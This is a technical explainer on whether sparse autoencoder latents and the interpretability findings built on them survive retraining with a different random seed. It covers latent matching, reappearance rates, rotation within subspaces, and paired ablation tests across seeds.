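# Do interpretability findings survive retraining the sparse autoencoder with a different seed?

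## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and what it means for a finding to replicate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts people can understand. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). On the standard view, the individual numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. An SAE therefore rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable property of the text, such as a legal citation or an adverb of frequency. They use these directions to trace how a model arrives at an output, steer what it writes, detect concepts and audit models for unwanted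 behaviour.

SAE training starts from random numbers. If those numbers change and everything else stays the same, the second SAE learns a partly different set of directions. A finding made with the first SAE could therefore be a fact about the language model or an accident of one training run.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The encoder, one of an SAE's two halves, takes an activation vector x and computes a score for each of the SAE's directions. Each score is the dot product of x with a vector of learned weights, plus a constant. A selection rule then turns the scores into coefficients, most of which are zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, keep 16 of 32,768 scores at each token, as Li reports in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026). A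 ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, and a penalty during training makes positive scores rare.

The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its direction and adds up the results. For a TopK SAE the whole computation fits on one line:

x̂ = D · TopK(Ex + e) + d

The rows of E are the encoder weights, the columns of D are the directions, e and d are constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. In a toy SAE with four directions and k = 2, scores of 3.1, 0.2, −1.4 and 1.8 give coefficients of 3.1, 0, 0 and 1.8. The reconstruction is then 3.1 times the first direction plus 1.8 times the fourth, plus d.

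One row of E and the corresponding column of D make up a *latent*, which is a direction and the rule for when it is active. The full set of directions from one training run is a *dictionary*. *Feature* is best kept for a property of the language model itself, which a latent may or may not capture.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², typically over hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. A ReLU SAE usually minimises that error plus an L1 penalty, which is α times the sum of all coefficients, where α sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Neither objective has a term for meaning or for agreement with some true list of features. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well with equally few latents, the objective does not favour either one.

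### What the training seed changes

The training seed sets an SAE's starting weights and, in some studies, the order in which it sees the data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), the best-known study of seed dependence, varied only the starting weights, so every SAE saw the same data in the same order. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) did the same on a larger scale. Li trained six pairs of SAEs from different starting weights, and two more SAEs that shared their starting weights but saw the data in different orders. A graph of connections between latents lost nearly as much when Li transferred it between those last two as it did between SAEs with different starting weights, so fixing the starting weights does not guarantee the same dictionary.

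An *evaluation seed* fixes the random sampling used when testing a finished SAE. Varying it shows how noisy the test is, but not how the SAE might have differed on another training run.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the divergence to the loss being nonconvex. It has many separate low points, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. They suspect that the abrupt cutoff in TopK makes this worse. They admit that one could have expected the different low points to share more latents than they did.

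### Finding a latent's counterpart

Two dictionaries cannot be compared entry by entry, because latents have no natural order. Shuffling the rows of E and the columns of D in the same way renumbers the latents, but the SAE still computes the same function. Latent 500 in one dictionary therefore has no particular relation to latent 500 in a dictionary trained with another seed, and a comparison has to begin by working out which latents correspond.

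Researchers usually compare two latents by their decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between the latents' directions. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.7 is far higher than chance would produce.

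Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both. EleutherAI, their research group, had explained the threshold in an earlier blog post, saying that it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree.

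A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share that neighbour. This takes much less time and memory than the Hungarian algorithm, which took EleutherAI eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory for 131,000 latents. The choice of rule seems to matter little, since Gerasimov and colleagues obtained almost the same set of matched latents with either (an overlap of 0.978, where 1 is identical).

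The share of latents that two SAEs have in common depends on how strictly a study defines a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that also passes the test on the encoder. Such measures can differ widely. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder agreed on the partner for 66.6% of the latents, but only 2.2% also cleared the 0.7 threshold on both. That experiment varied the amount of data, so it isn't direct evidence about seeds, but it shows that a percentage of "shared" latents means little unless the matching rule is also given.

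Cosine also measures only agreement in direction, while two latents can agree in the inputs on which they are active or in their effect on the model's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can agree fully in direction and not at all in activity, or the reverse. They constructed SAEs with perfect reconstruction in which two latents have a decoder cosine of 1 but are never active together, and others in which two latents are always active together, in fixed proportion, but have directions at right angles. In the first case, for example, one latent could be active only on English text and the other only on French.

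These examples are constructed, and the problem may be less severe in practice. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched dictionaries for a vision model by decoder cosine similarity, and then by how strongly each latent responded to 50,000 images. Both procedures ranked the training methods in the same order for consistency across three seeds. This supports using cosine similarity to compare methods, but it is weaker evidence that any single pair is correctly matched.

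### How many latents come back

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the first 8 billion tokens of the model's own training text. The cosine similarities between matched latents formed a high cluster, where the latents were close counterparts, and a low cluster, where they were more or less unrelated. Two seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, two seeds shared 30% with an SAE of about 131,000 latents.

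They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, which made nine. Taking each dictionary in turn as the base, they found that about 35% of its latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of turning up in another dictionary, the share still missing after eight tries would be 0.58 to the eighth power, or a little over 1%. The real share is nearly thirty times as large, so the chance must differ greatly between latents, with some recurring often and others hardly ever. Their own curve fit supports this, because the number of latents without a counterpart falls slowly as seeds are added, and a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline better than one that does not.

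The first preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025), has the same title and gives the same figures of 42%, 30% and about 35%. The main change is that the preprint calls latents without a close counterpart *orphans*, while the conference version calls them unpaired. EleutherAI's earlier blog post differs more, reporting 53% shared latents for SAEs of the same width on the same layer. Adding a third SAE reduced the first one's orphan share from 47% to 35%, a level the papers reached only with nine SAEs. An eleven-point gap between accounts of nearly the same experiment is a good reason not to rely on the exact value.

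Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs from different starting weights to measure how much latents vary in how often they reappear. Each SAE was trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They took one dictionary as the anchor and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. That count divided by 95 estimates the latent's *reappearance probability*. The mean was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. Just over half (52.2%) reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 9.8% reappeared in at most 5% (four or fewer). The rest fell in between, many of them towards the upper end.

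The mean reappearance probability is also the share of latents that find a counterpart in an average second dictionary, so the 75% for GPT-2 measures nearly the same thing as the 42% for Pythia. The studies differ in the model, the place in the network, the width of the dictionary and the matching rule, and Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder when matching latents. Nobody has determined how much each of these differences contributes to the gap between the two figures. The studies do not contradict each other, since both find that a large group of latents recur and the rest do not.

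The overlap between seeds depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and earlier work with small ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the ReLU SAE's greater consistency came with worse reconstruction. With about 62 active latents per token, 0.3% of its latents had very low reappearance and 81.0% had very high reappearance, but it explained 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. Raising k from 32 to 80 improved the TopK SAE's reconstruction but raised the share of rarely reappearing latents from 5.3% to 11.8%. That share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

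### Are the orphans worth having?

Some orphans can be explained well, so a researcher can't dismiss them all as noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples of text where it was active, then use that explanation to tell new passages where the latent was active from passages where it was not. Latents that recurred across more seeds had better explanations on average, and most poorly matched latents had low or middling scores, but a fair number of orphans scored well. One latent in the first dictionary, active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, where guessing would give 0.5. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary had a decoder cosine of only about 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose picked this example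 for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. A researcher who trained only the second SAE could have missed the citation latent.

However, a good explanation is limited evidence that a latent represents something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Latents from those SAEs could still get high explanation scores, but few of them reappeared across seeds. An orphan with a convincing description may be a real feature that only one run found, or a pattern in the text that almost any network would preserve.

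In the trained GPT-2, explanations of the rarely reappearing latents tended to describe the spelling of words, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word or a name beginning with "Mc". The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of these explanations, compared with 11.3% of those for the latents that nearly always came back. Explanations of the latter more often described phrases, grammatical roles and topics. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that masking the rarely reappearing latents affected the model's predictions less than masking the ones that nearly always came back. As a group, the rarely reappearing latents occupied regions of activation space that did recur across seeds, so losing one can matter less than a raw count suggests.

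### What happens as dictionaries get wider

Researchers generally want wide dictionaries because they have room for rarer and more specific features. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of latents shared between seeds falls as the number of latents grows. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found the same in SAEs trained on Gemini embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. They retrained dictionaries of three widths with a new seed and matched latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

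| Latents in the dictionary | k | Latents with a match in the other seed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share falls, but the number of matched latents grows almost fortyfold. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory that a model has a fixed stock of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, widening a dictionary enlarges the core of latents that other seeds also find, but it also adds many that they often miss. The comparison across widths is confounded because k doubles at the largest width, and a larger k alone lowers the overlap. Training may also contribute, because with the same k and number of tokens, each latent in a wider dictionary is active less often on average and has fewer examples to learn from.

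Reproducibility does not always fall as dictionaries get wider. Gerasimov and colleagues widened their TopK dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on several models and layers. The share of latents that rarely reappeared fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Greater width is a reason to expect less reproducible latents, but its effect has to be measured for each model and layer.

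### Four kinds of claim

Researchers use SAEs to support different kinds of claim, so we can't tell from these percentages whether a given finding would survive a new seed. Four kinds of claim need separate treatment. For each, we can distinguish *exact replication*, in which the same latents appear again, from *replication of the conclusion*, in which the claim holds again even if different latents support it.

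| The claim is about | An everyday example | Exact replication | Replication of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named latent | "Latent 12,314 is active on country names in Supreme Court citations." | The second dictionary has a latent with nearly the same direction. | Some latent in the second dictionary picks out the same citations. |
| A selected set of latents | "These twenty latents carry the choice between 'is' and 'are'." | The same selection method returns counterparts of the same twenty. | The method returns a set that matters about as much for the choice. |
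| An aggregate score | "This dictionary explains 89% of the variance." | None: the score names no latents. | The second dictionary scores about the same. |
| The model itself | "The model registers whether the subject is plural and uses this to choose the verb." | The same latents support the statement. | A fresh analysis with the second dictionary supports the same statement. |

Claims about a specific named latent are the most vulnerable to a change of seed. Retraining can't falsify a claim that is only about one set of saved weights, but most people who publish such claims also want the latent to represent something in the model. In that case, the probability that the latent reappears in other runs matters. The average for the dictionary is a poor substitute, because one latent may reappear in all 95 other runs and another in none. High cosine similarity isn't sufficient evidence of a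 match either, because a latent with the right direction may activate on the wrong inputs.

The way latents are selected also complicates replication. A researcher picks twenty latents by ranking thousands on some measure of importance and keeping the top of the list. With another seed, all twenty might have close counterparts, but a few of those might drop to around rank 25 and be replaced by others. The second set might also consist largely of new latents, without close counterparts in the first, that together have the same effect. If a study reports only the overlap between the two sets, readers can't tell whether the finding failed to replicate or the selection changed in a way that doesn't affect it.

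Aggregate scores average over many latents, so they can stay the same while the individual latents change. Peng and colleagues counted how many latents in a dictionary of 32,768 had a match in every larger dictionary they had trained. The share was 48.5% with the original seed and 48.8% with a new one, although only 54.5% of the latents matched between those two dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of training data. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations about as well as the reference SAE trained on 500 million, but only 28.9% of its latents met the strict test for being shared. A researcher who has checked only aggregate scores therefore has no evidence that the individual latents are stable.

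When a claim is about the model, the SAE is a measuring instrument, so a second dictionary should give the same answer but need not contain the same latents. This test is weak unless the researcher repeats the whole analysis with the new dictionary, including the search for relevant latents and any choice of thresholds. Looking up the counterparts of latents already selected from the first dictionary is easier, but it skips the step at which a different seed might have led the researcher to a different result.

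## Why two dictionaries can disagree on latents and agree on results

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well but split them into different latents. Any result that depends only on the full reconstruction is then the same with both, but a result that depends on an individual latent may differ.

### One activation written in two ways

Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and one activation is (2, 2). The first dictionary has directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and reconstructs the activation exactly with coefficients of 2 and 2. The second has the same directions rotated by 30 degrees, (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.866), and also reconstructs the activation exactly, with coefficients of 2.732 and 0.732.

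| | Directions at 0° and 90° | Directions at 30° and 120° |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 2 and 2 | 2.732 and 0.732 |
| Reconstruction | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Output of a linear probe with weights 1 and −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed by ablating both latents | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Removed by ablating the first latent | (2, 0) | (2.366, 1.366) |

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, with weights trained to detect a concept. Both dictionaries give the probe the same reconstruction, so it produces the same output. Ablating both latents leaves (0, 0) with either dictionary, so the rest of the model, however complicated, also produces the same output.

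The two dictionaries give different results when we ablate only the first latent in each. The removed vectors differ by (0.366, 1.366), which has a squared length of 2, half that of the first removed vector. Yet the two latents have a decoder cosine of 0.87, well above the usual threshold of 0.7.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula for this relative error at the layer where the ablation takes place:

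error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, and ρ measures how close the two latents' coefficients are to proportional across tokens, with a value of 1 when they are exactly proportional. The ratio r is the overall size of the second latent's coefficients divided by the overall size of the first's. In the example, c is 0.866, ρ is 1 and r is 1.366, so the error is 0.5. Li treats two ablations as equivalent only if the error is at most 0.25, so these two don't count as equivalent.

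The formula also shows that a cosine of 0.7 guarantees little. The error is smallest when r equals cρ, where it is 1 − (cρ)². A pair with a cosine of exactly 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if both latents are always active together. An error of 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87.

### When the data settle the choice

Training sometimes favors one such dictionary over another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that rotating a pair of directions within their plane may leave the reconstruction error unchanged, but that sparsity and the distribution of the data can single out one set. In our example, coefficients can't be negative, so both dictionaries are exact only for activations between 30 and 90 degrees. The activation (4, 0) would need a coefficient of −2 in the second dictionary. If activations like that are common,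 the first dictionary reconstructs the data better, and training favors it. If all activations have the same length and are spread evenly between 30 and 90 degrees, both dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, and an L1 penalty doesn't favor either because the sum of the coefficients has the same average in both.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best dictionaries must meet when the objective is reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Sparse features that occur independently of each other meet these conditions whatever the angle between their directions. Two features that are never off at the same time fail if their directions are similar, because merging them lowers the objective. Strongly correlated features can still meet the conditions if they switch on and off together. Small dictionaries that Dorrell trained on artificial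 data followed this pattern. However, more than one dictionary may meet the conditions, so the conditions are better for ruling latents out than for guaranteeing that a particular latent will return after retraining.

Guaranteeing that the latents agree requires stronger assumptions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that two SAEs must nearly agree, latent by latent, under three conditions: both reconstruct almost every activation closely, directions that are active together are close to perpendicular, and the latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

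Some properties of a model seem to break these assumptions because they have no single direction. For instance, the months of the year form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found twelve SAE latents that contributed most to that ring. They also proved that if a property's activations lie evenly in all directions of a subspace, an L1 penalty favors using more directions than the few needed to span the subspace.

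The activation (2, 2) shows why. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 and an error term of half the squared error, the best coefficients for directions at 0 and 90 degrees are both 1.9, which leaves (0.1, 0.1) unexplained. A third direction at 45 degrees lines up with that remainder, so using it a little reduces the error term by more than it increases the penalty. But when the activations are spread evenly in all directions, rotating the whole set of latents leaves the objective unchanged, so the starting weights can determine which rotation is learned.

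*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about concepts that lie along curves and surfaces. Several sets of latents can cover the same shape, so different starting weights may lead to different but equally valid decompositions. On this view, some of the disagreement between seeds comes from looking for single directions where the model has none.

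### Direction, activity and effect

So far we have looked at one activation at a time. Across many inputs, two latents can also differ in when they are active, and the later layers can make their effects more or less alike than their directions. Suvorikova and colleagues set out how these differences combine. They define three similarities, each of which is a cosine:

- *Decoder similarity* compares the latents' directions. It is the decoder cosine.
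- *Activation similarity*, or co-activation, compares their coefficients over many inputs. It is the same quantity as ρ in Li's formula.
- *Causal similarity* compares the changes in the model's output when we ablate one latent and, separately, the other.

If h₁ and h₂ are the coefficients of the two latents and E is the average over inputs, co-activation is

ρ = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] · E[h₂²])

If two latents are each active on 100 tokens, always with the same strength, and share 60 of those tokens, their co-activation is 0.6.

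Even when reconstruction is perfect, two latents can have similar decoder directions but activate on different inputs, or have different directions but activate on the same inputs. For example, two latents with the same direction might divide the activations by strength, with one active up to a strength of 2 and the other only above 2.

Causal similarity depends on both. To first order, meaning for changes small enough that the later layers respond in proportion, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

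causal similarity = ρ × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of the two latents. J is the Jacobian of the later layers, a matrix that turns a small change in the activation into the resulting change in the output. Ablating the first latent changes the activation by −h₁d₁, and so changes the output by about −h₁Jd₁. The same goes for the second latent. Taking the dot product of the two effects and averaging over inputs gives E[h₁h₂] times the dot product of Jd₁ and Jd₂, and dividing by the sizes of the effects leaves the two factors above.

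Causal similarity can't exceed the first factor, so two latents with a co-activation of 0.6 can't have a causal similarity above 0.6, however well their directions agree. The second factor can be far from the decoder cosine. For example, the earlier directions at 0 and 30 degrees have a cosine of 0.87. After the later layers transform them, their cosine falls to 0.5 if those layers triple the second entry of the activation, and rises to 0.98 if they shrink that entry to a third.

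Two latents can have a decoder cosine of 0.98 and still push the output in opposite directions when ablated. This can happen when their decoder directions share a large component that has no effect on the output and differ in the sign of a small component that does. Perpendicular directions can also have the same effect, if the later layers map both to the same change in the output.

The equation assumes that the later layers are differentiable, that each ablation is small, and that J is the same for every input. If J varies, only an upper bound holds, which is a version of co-activation that gives more weight to inputs on which the ablations have larger effects. Causal similarity also ignores the size of effects, so it can be 1 even if one ablation has twice the effect of the other. Li's error does count that difference. Suvorikova and colleagues' experiments compared activation patterns,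 not ablation effects, so the evidence for the equation is the proof itself.

### Subspaces that come back when latents do not

If retraining often rotates latents within a shared subspace, that subspace should recur even where its latents don't. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They first compared how many dimensions the directions of different latents occupy, using *effective rank*, a count of dimensions that accounts for how unevenly the directions are spread across them. Effective rank is 1 for many copies of one direction and 768, the maximum in GPT-2, for 768 perpendicular directions.

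In samples of equal size, latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries had an effective rank of 0.81 times the maximum, or about 620 dimensions. The effective rank was 0.65 times the maximum (about 500 dimensions) for latents that reappeared in at most 5%, and 0.59 times (about 450) for those that reappeared in at most 1%.

Gerasimov and colleagues took the strongest dimensions of the group of latents that rarely reappear in one dictionary and measured how much of the same group in another dictionary lay within them. The subspace from one seed approximated the subspace from another well. They also trained a classifier to recognise rarely reappearing latents from their directions alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, levelled off at 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cutoff for "rarely". The score was nearly the same on a dictionary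 from another seed.

The classifier is stronger evidence than the subspace overlap, because a subspace of 450 to 500 effective dimensions takes up more than half of the space, and two of that size would overlap considerably by chance. The classifier had to distinguish the rarely reappearing latents from all the others, and what it learned about their location carried over. The region where latents tend to be unstable therefore stays fairly similar from seed to seed.

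Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with known features to test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause this pattern. Of the 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 had directions spread over the whole space and 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs with different seeds to recover the features. The latents for the 80 features outside the plane reappeared almost every time and matched the true directions. The latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than random subspaces would be.

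Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain that low figure. Twenty directions around a circle are 18 degrees apart on average, and a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If every SAE had spread twenty latents around the plane, nearly all of them would have had a match. The learned latents must either have bunched together or picked up components from outside the plane.

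Gerasimov and colleagues could still partly recover the true directions. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error back to that latent's direction, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the true features than the original latents were. The method requires knowing the number of hidden features in advance, and putting the new directions into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction, so it is only a diagnostic for artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the artificial model does not prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises in this way.

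### What to expect for each kind of claim

The theory predicts that some claims about a single named latent will survive retraining much better than others. A latent should reappear if it corresponds to a sparse feature that has its own direction and occurs alongside a variety of other features. A latent that covers one stretch of a ring, or one of many directions in a crowded plane, is much less likely to reappear. It may still have a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold, but ablating that counterpart can have a substantially different effect from ablating the original.

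A selected set of latents should give more consistent results across dictionaries if it includes all of a dictionary's latents in the relevant subspace. In the example, ablating both latents had the same effect with either dictionary, and the same should hold for a group of latents that together reconstruct one dominant direction. If the set includes only some of the subspace's latents, the results should differ. Even with a complete set, results from real dictionaries will differ somewhat, because latents outside the set usually point partly into the same subspace.

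Aggregate scores based on the whole reconstruction should change least, since neither reconstruction error nor a linear probe on the reconstruction depends on how the dictionary divides the reconstruction among its latents. A score that allows only a few latents can change more. Suppose a probe has to detect a large first entry using only one latent. The first latent of the unrotated dictionary measures exactly that entry. The first latent of the rotated dictionary has a larger coefficient on (1, 4) than on (2, 2), although the first entry of (1, 4) is only half as large. Averaging over many concepts may hide such changes, because a new seed can raise the score for some concepts and lower it for others.

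Whether a claim about the model holds with both dictionaries depends on how it is worded. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs point to different mechanisms, they can't both be right, while Bhalla and colleagues hold that different decompositions can be equally valid. These views seem to conflict, but the example is compatible with both. Either dictionary supports the claim that the model carries information in this plane and that removing it changes the output. Only one supports the claim that the model has a separate feature at 30 degrees, and the other supports a rival claim equally well. Conclusions about what information the model uses should therefore survive retraining more often than conclusions about how many parts the information has or where one part ends.

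### Where these predictions could fail

Ablations are often too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the resulting error in causal similarity, and their bound depends on how sharply the later layers curve along the whole path from the original activation to the ablated one. The curvature at the starting point isn't enough to bound the error. For example, z + Kz³ has slope 1 and no curvature at z = 0, so a first-order approximation predicts that a step from 0 to −1 changes it by −1. The actual change is −1 − K, and K can be arbitrarily large.

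Even so, in the vision models Li tested, comparing two ablations at the layer where they take place usually predicted whether their effects on the final output would agree. The prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 matched pairs in each setting. The ranking of pairs by error at the layer matched the ranking at the output less closely for ablations at layer 6 than at layer 11, which has fewer layers after it. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, on images not used to select it. Later layers can therefore amplify a small difference, though they rarely did so enough to change whether the two effects agreed.

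Imperfect reconstruction is a more basic problem, because the example assumed that both dictionaries had exactly the same total. The main GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues explain about 89% of the variance, so a typical error is about a third as long as the activation's deviation from its mean. If two dictionaries miss different parts of the activation, even a probe on the full reconstruction can give different results on each.

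Nelson and colleagues also proved that two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on some inputs. They found a large gap between dictionary similarity and activation overlap in TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents had an overlap of only 0.40 (the number in common divided by the number in either set). With 40 active latents per token, that is about 23 in common.

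Better reconstruction did not reliably increase overlap. Nelson and colleagues modified the SAE in several ways, including giving it a more powerful encoder, and on artificial data the new version reached almost perfect reconstruction and an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia-160M it again had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions they tried, but also the lowest overlap, at 0.375. They suspect that optimisation is now the main obstacle. Their guarantee applies as the error approaches zero, and SAEs on real models are still far from that.

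Finally, the theorems compare latents already chosen, but in most analyses researchers choose them with a cutoff. Suppose a researcher ablates every latent whose coefficient is at least 1. With the first dictionary, this removes both latents and therefore all of (2, 2). With the second, it removes only one latent and leaves (−0.366, 0.634). A cutoff of 0.7 would remove all of (2, 2) with either dictionary. The dictionaries agree exactly on the total, so whether the finding replicates here depends only on the cutoff.

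## Paired experiments: removing a latent and its counterpart from another seed

A direct way to test a claim about one latent is to remove the latent, remove its counterpart from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compare how each removal changes the model's output. Li did this in November 2026 for thousands of pairs in two vision models. The two removals had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. In a smaller experiment on the language model GPT-2, the figure was about 23%.

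### The output test

The vision models are DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each divides an image into small square patches and represents each patch as a vector, which twelve layers update in turn. An SAE can split these vectors into latents, as it does with a language model's activations.

Li's *output test* has four steps:

1. Run the model on an image up to the layer whose activations the SAEs reconstruct.
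2. Subtract the first latent's contribution, which is its coefficient times its direction, from every vector at that layer. Run the remaining layers and record the change in the output, δ₁.
3. Go back to the unedited activations, subtract the contribution of the counterpart from the second SAE, and record the change in the output, δ₂.
4. Add up the results over 500 images and compute the output error:

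output error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

A pair passes if its output error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. The error is 0.25 if the second ablation has the same effect at half the strength, and 1 if it has no effect. The second ablation can fail either by missing part of the original effect or by adding a side effect of its own.

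The ablation removes only the latent's contribution, so the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place and can't distort the comparison. Li chose ablation over steering because ablation has no strength to tune.

Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with dictionaries of 6,144 latents and fixed the bound at 0.25 before measuring three new settings. Each changed only the layer, the model or the width of the dictionary. Every setting had five ReLU SAEs, whose seeds determined the starting weights and the order of the data. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE, or 640 per setting, and used the Hungarian algorithm on the decoder directions to find each latent's counterpart in the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

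### How many pairs passed

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in each dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average number active per vector | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Share that passes at a bound of 0.1 | 7.5% | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| Share that passes at a bound of 0.5 | 16.3% | 46.3% | 74.9% |
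| Pairs that pass on 500 fresh images | 316 | 1,045 | 1,783 |

Raising the bound from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only 9 to 14 percentage points to the pass rate, so most pairs either agree closely or differ a lot. The counts also hardly changed on 500 images that Li had not used for training or for fitting any rule, or when Li drew a second sample of 128 latents from each SAE (298, 994 and 1,812 passes).

In the development setting, 41% of pairs passed. Switching from DINOv2 to SigLIP left that figure almost unchanged, halving the width raised it to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The width result agrees with the earlier finding that smaller dictionaries often share a larger fraction of their latents. The layer 6 result is harder to interpret because the SAEs there had 552 latents active at once, far more than in the other two settings, and a dictionary that dense may be less reproducible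 at any layer.

The 12% pass rate is much higher than the rates in Li's controls. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had random decoder directions and only its encoder was trained. In the two layer 11 settings, Li also trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

The most informative control kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, pairing each latent with another latent's counterpart. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, while the correct matches for the same latents passed in 54, 230 and 356 of 512 cases. Passing therefore depends on finding the right counterpart, and pairing arbitrary latents from well-trained SAEs is not enough.

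### How a pair with nearly the same direction can fail

Li called a match *strong* if the two latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both their decoder directions and their encoder weights, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's test for a shared latent. In the three settings, only strong matches passed the ablation test, but 208 of 512 failed it at layer 6 of DINOv2 (41%), 281 of 1,338 for SigLIP (21%) and 226 of 2,016 at half width (11%). Counting shared latents by cosine therefore overstates how many ablation results will carry over to another seed.

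To see why, we can go back to Li's formula for the error at the layer where the ablation takes place, which Li calls the *layer error*:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

The formula comes from comparing the two latents' contributions to each vector, z₁d₁ and z₂d₂, where z₁ and z₂ are coefficients and d₁ and d₂ are directions. The squared distance between the contributions is z₁² + z₂² − 2z₁z₂c, where c is the decoder cosine. Summing over all vectors and dividing by Σz₁², the squared size of the first contribution, gives 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where r is the overall size of the second latent's coefficients relative to the first's and ρ is the latents' co-activation.

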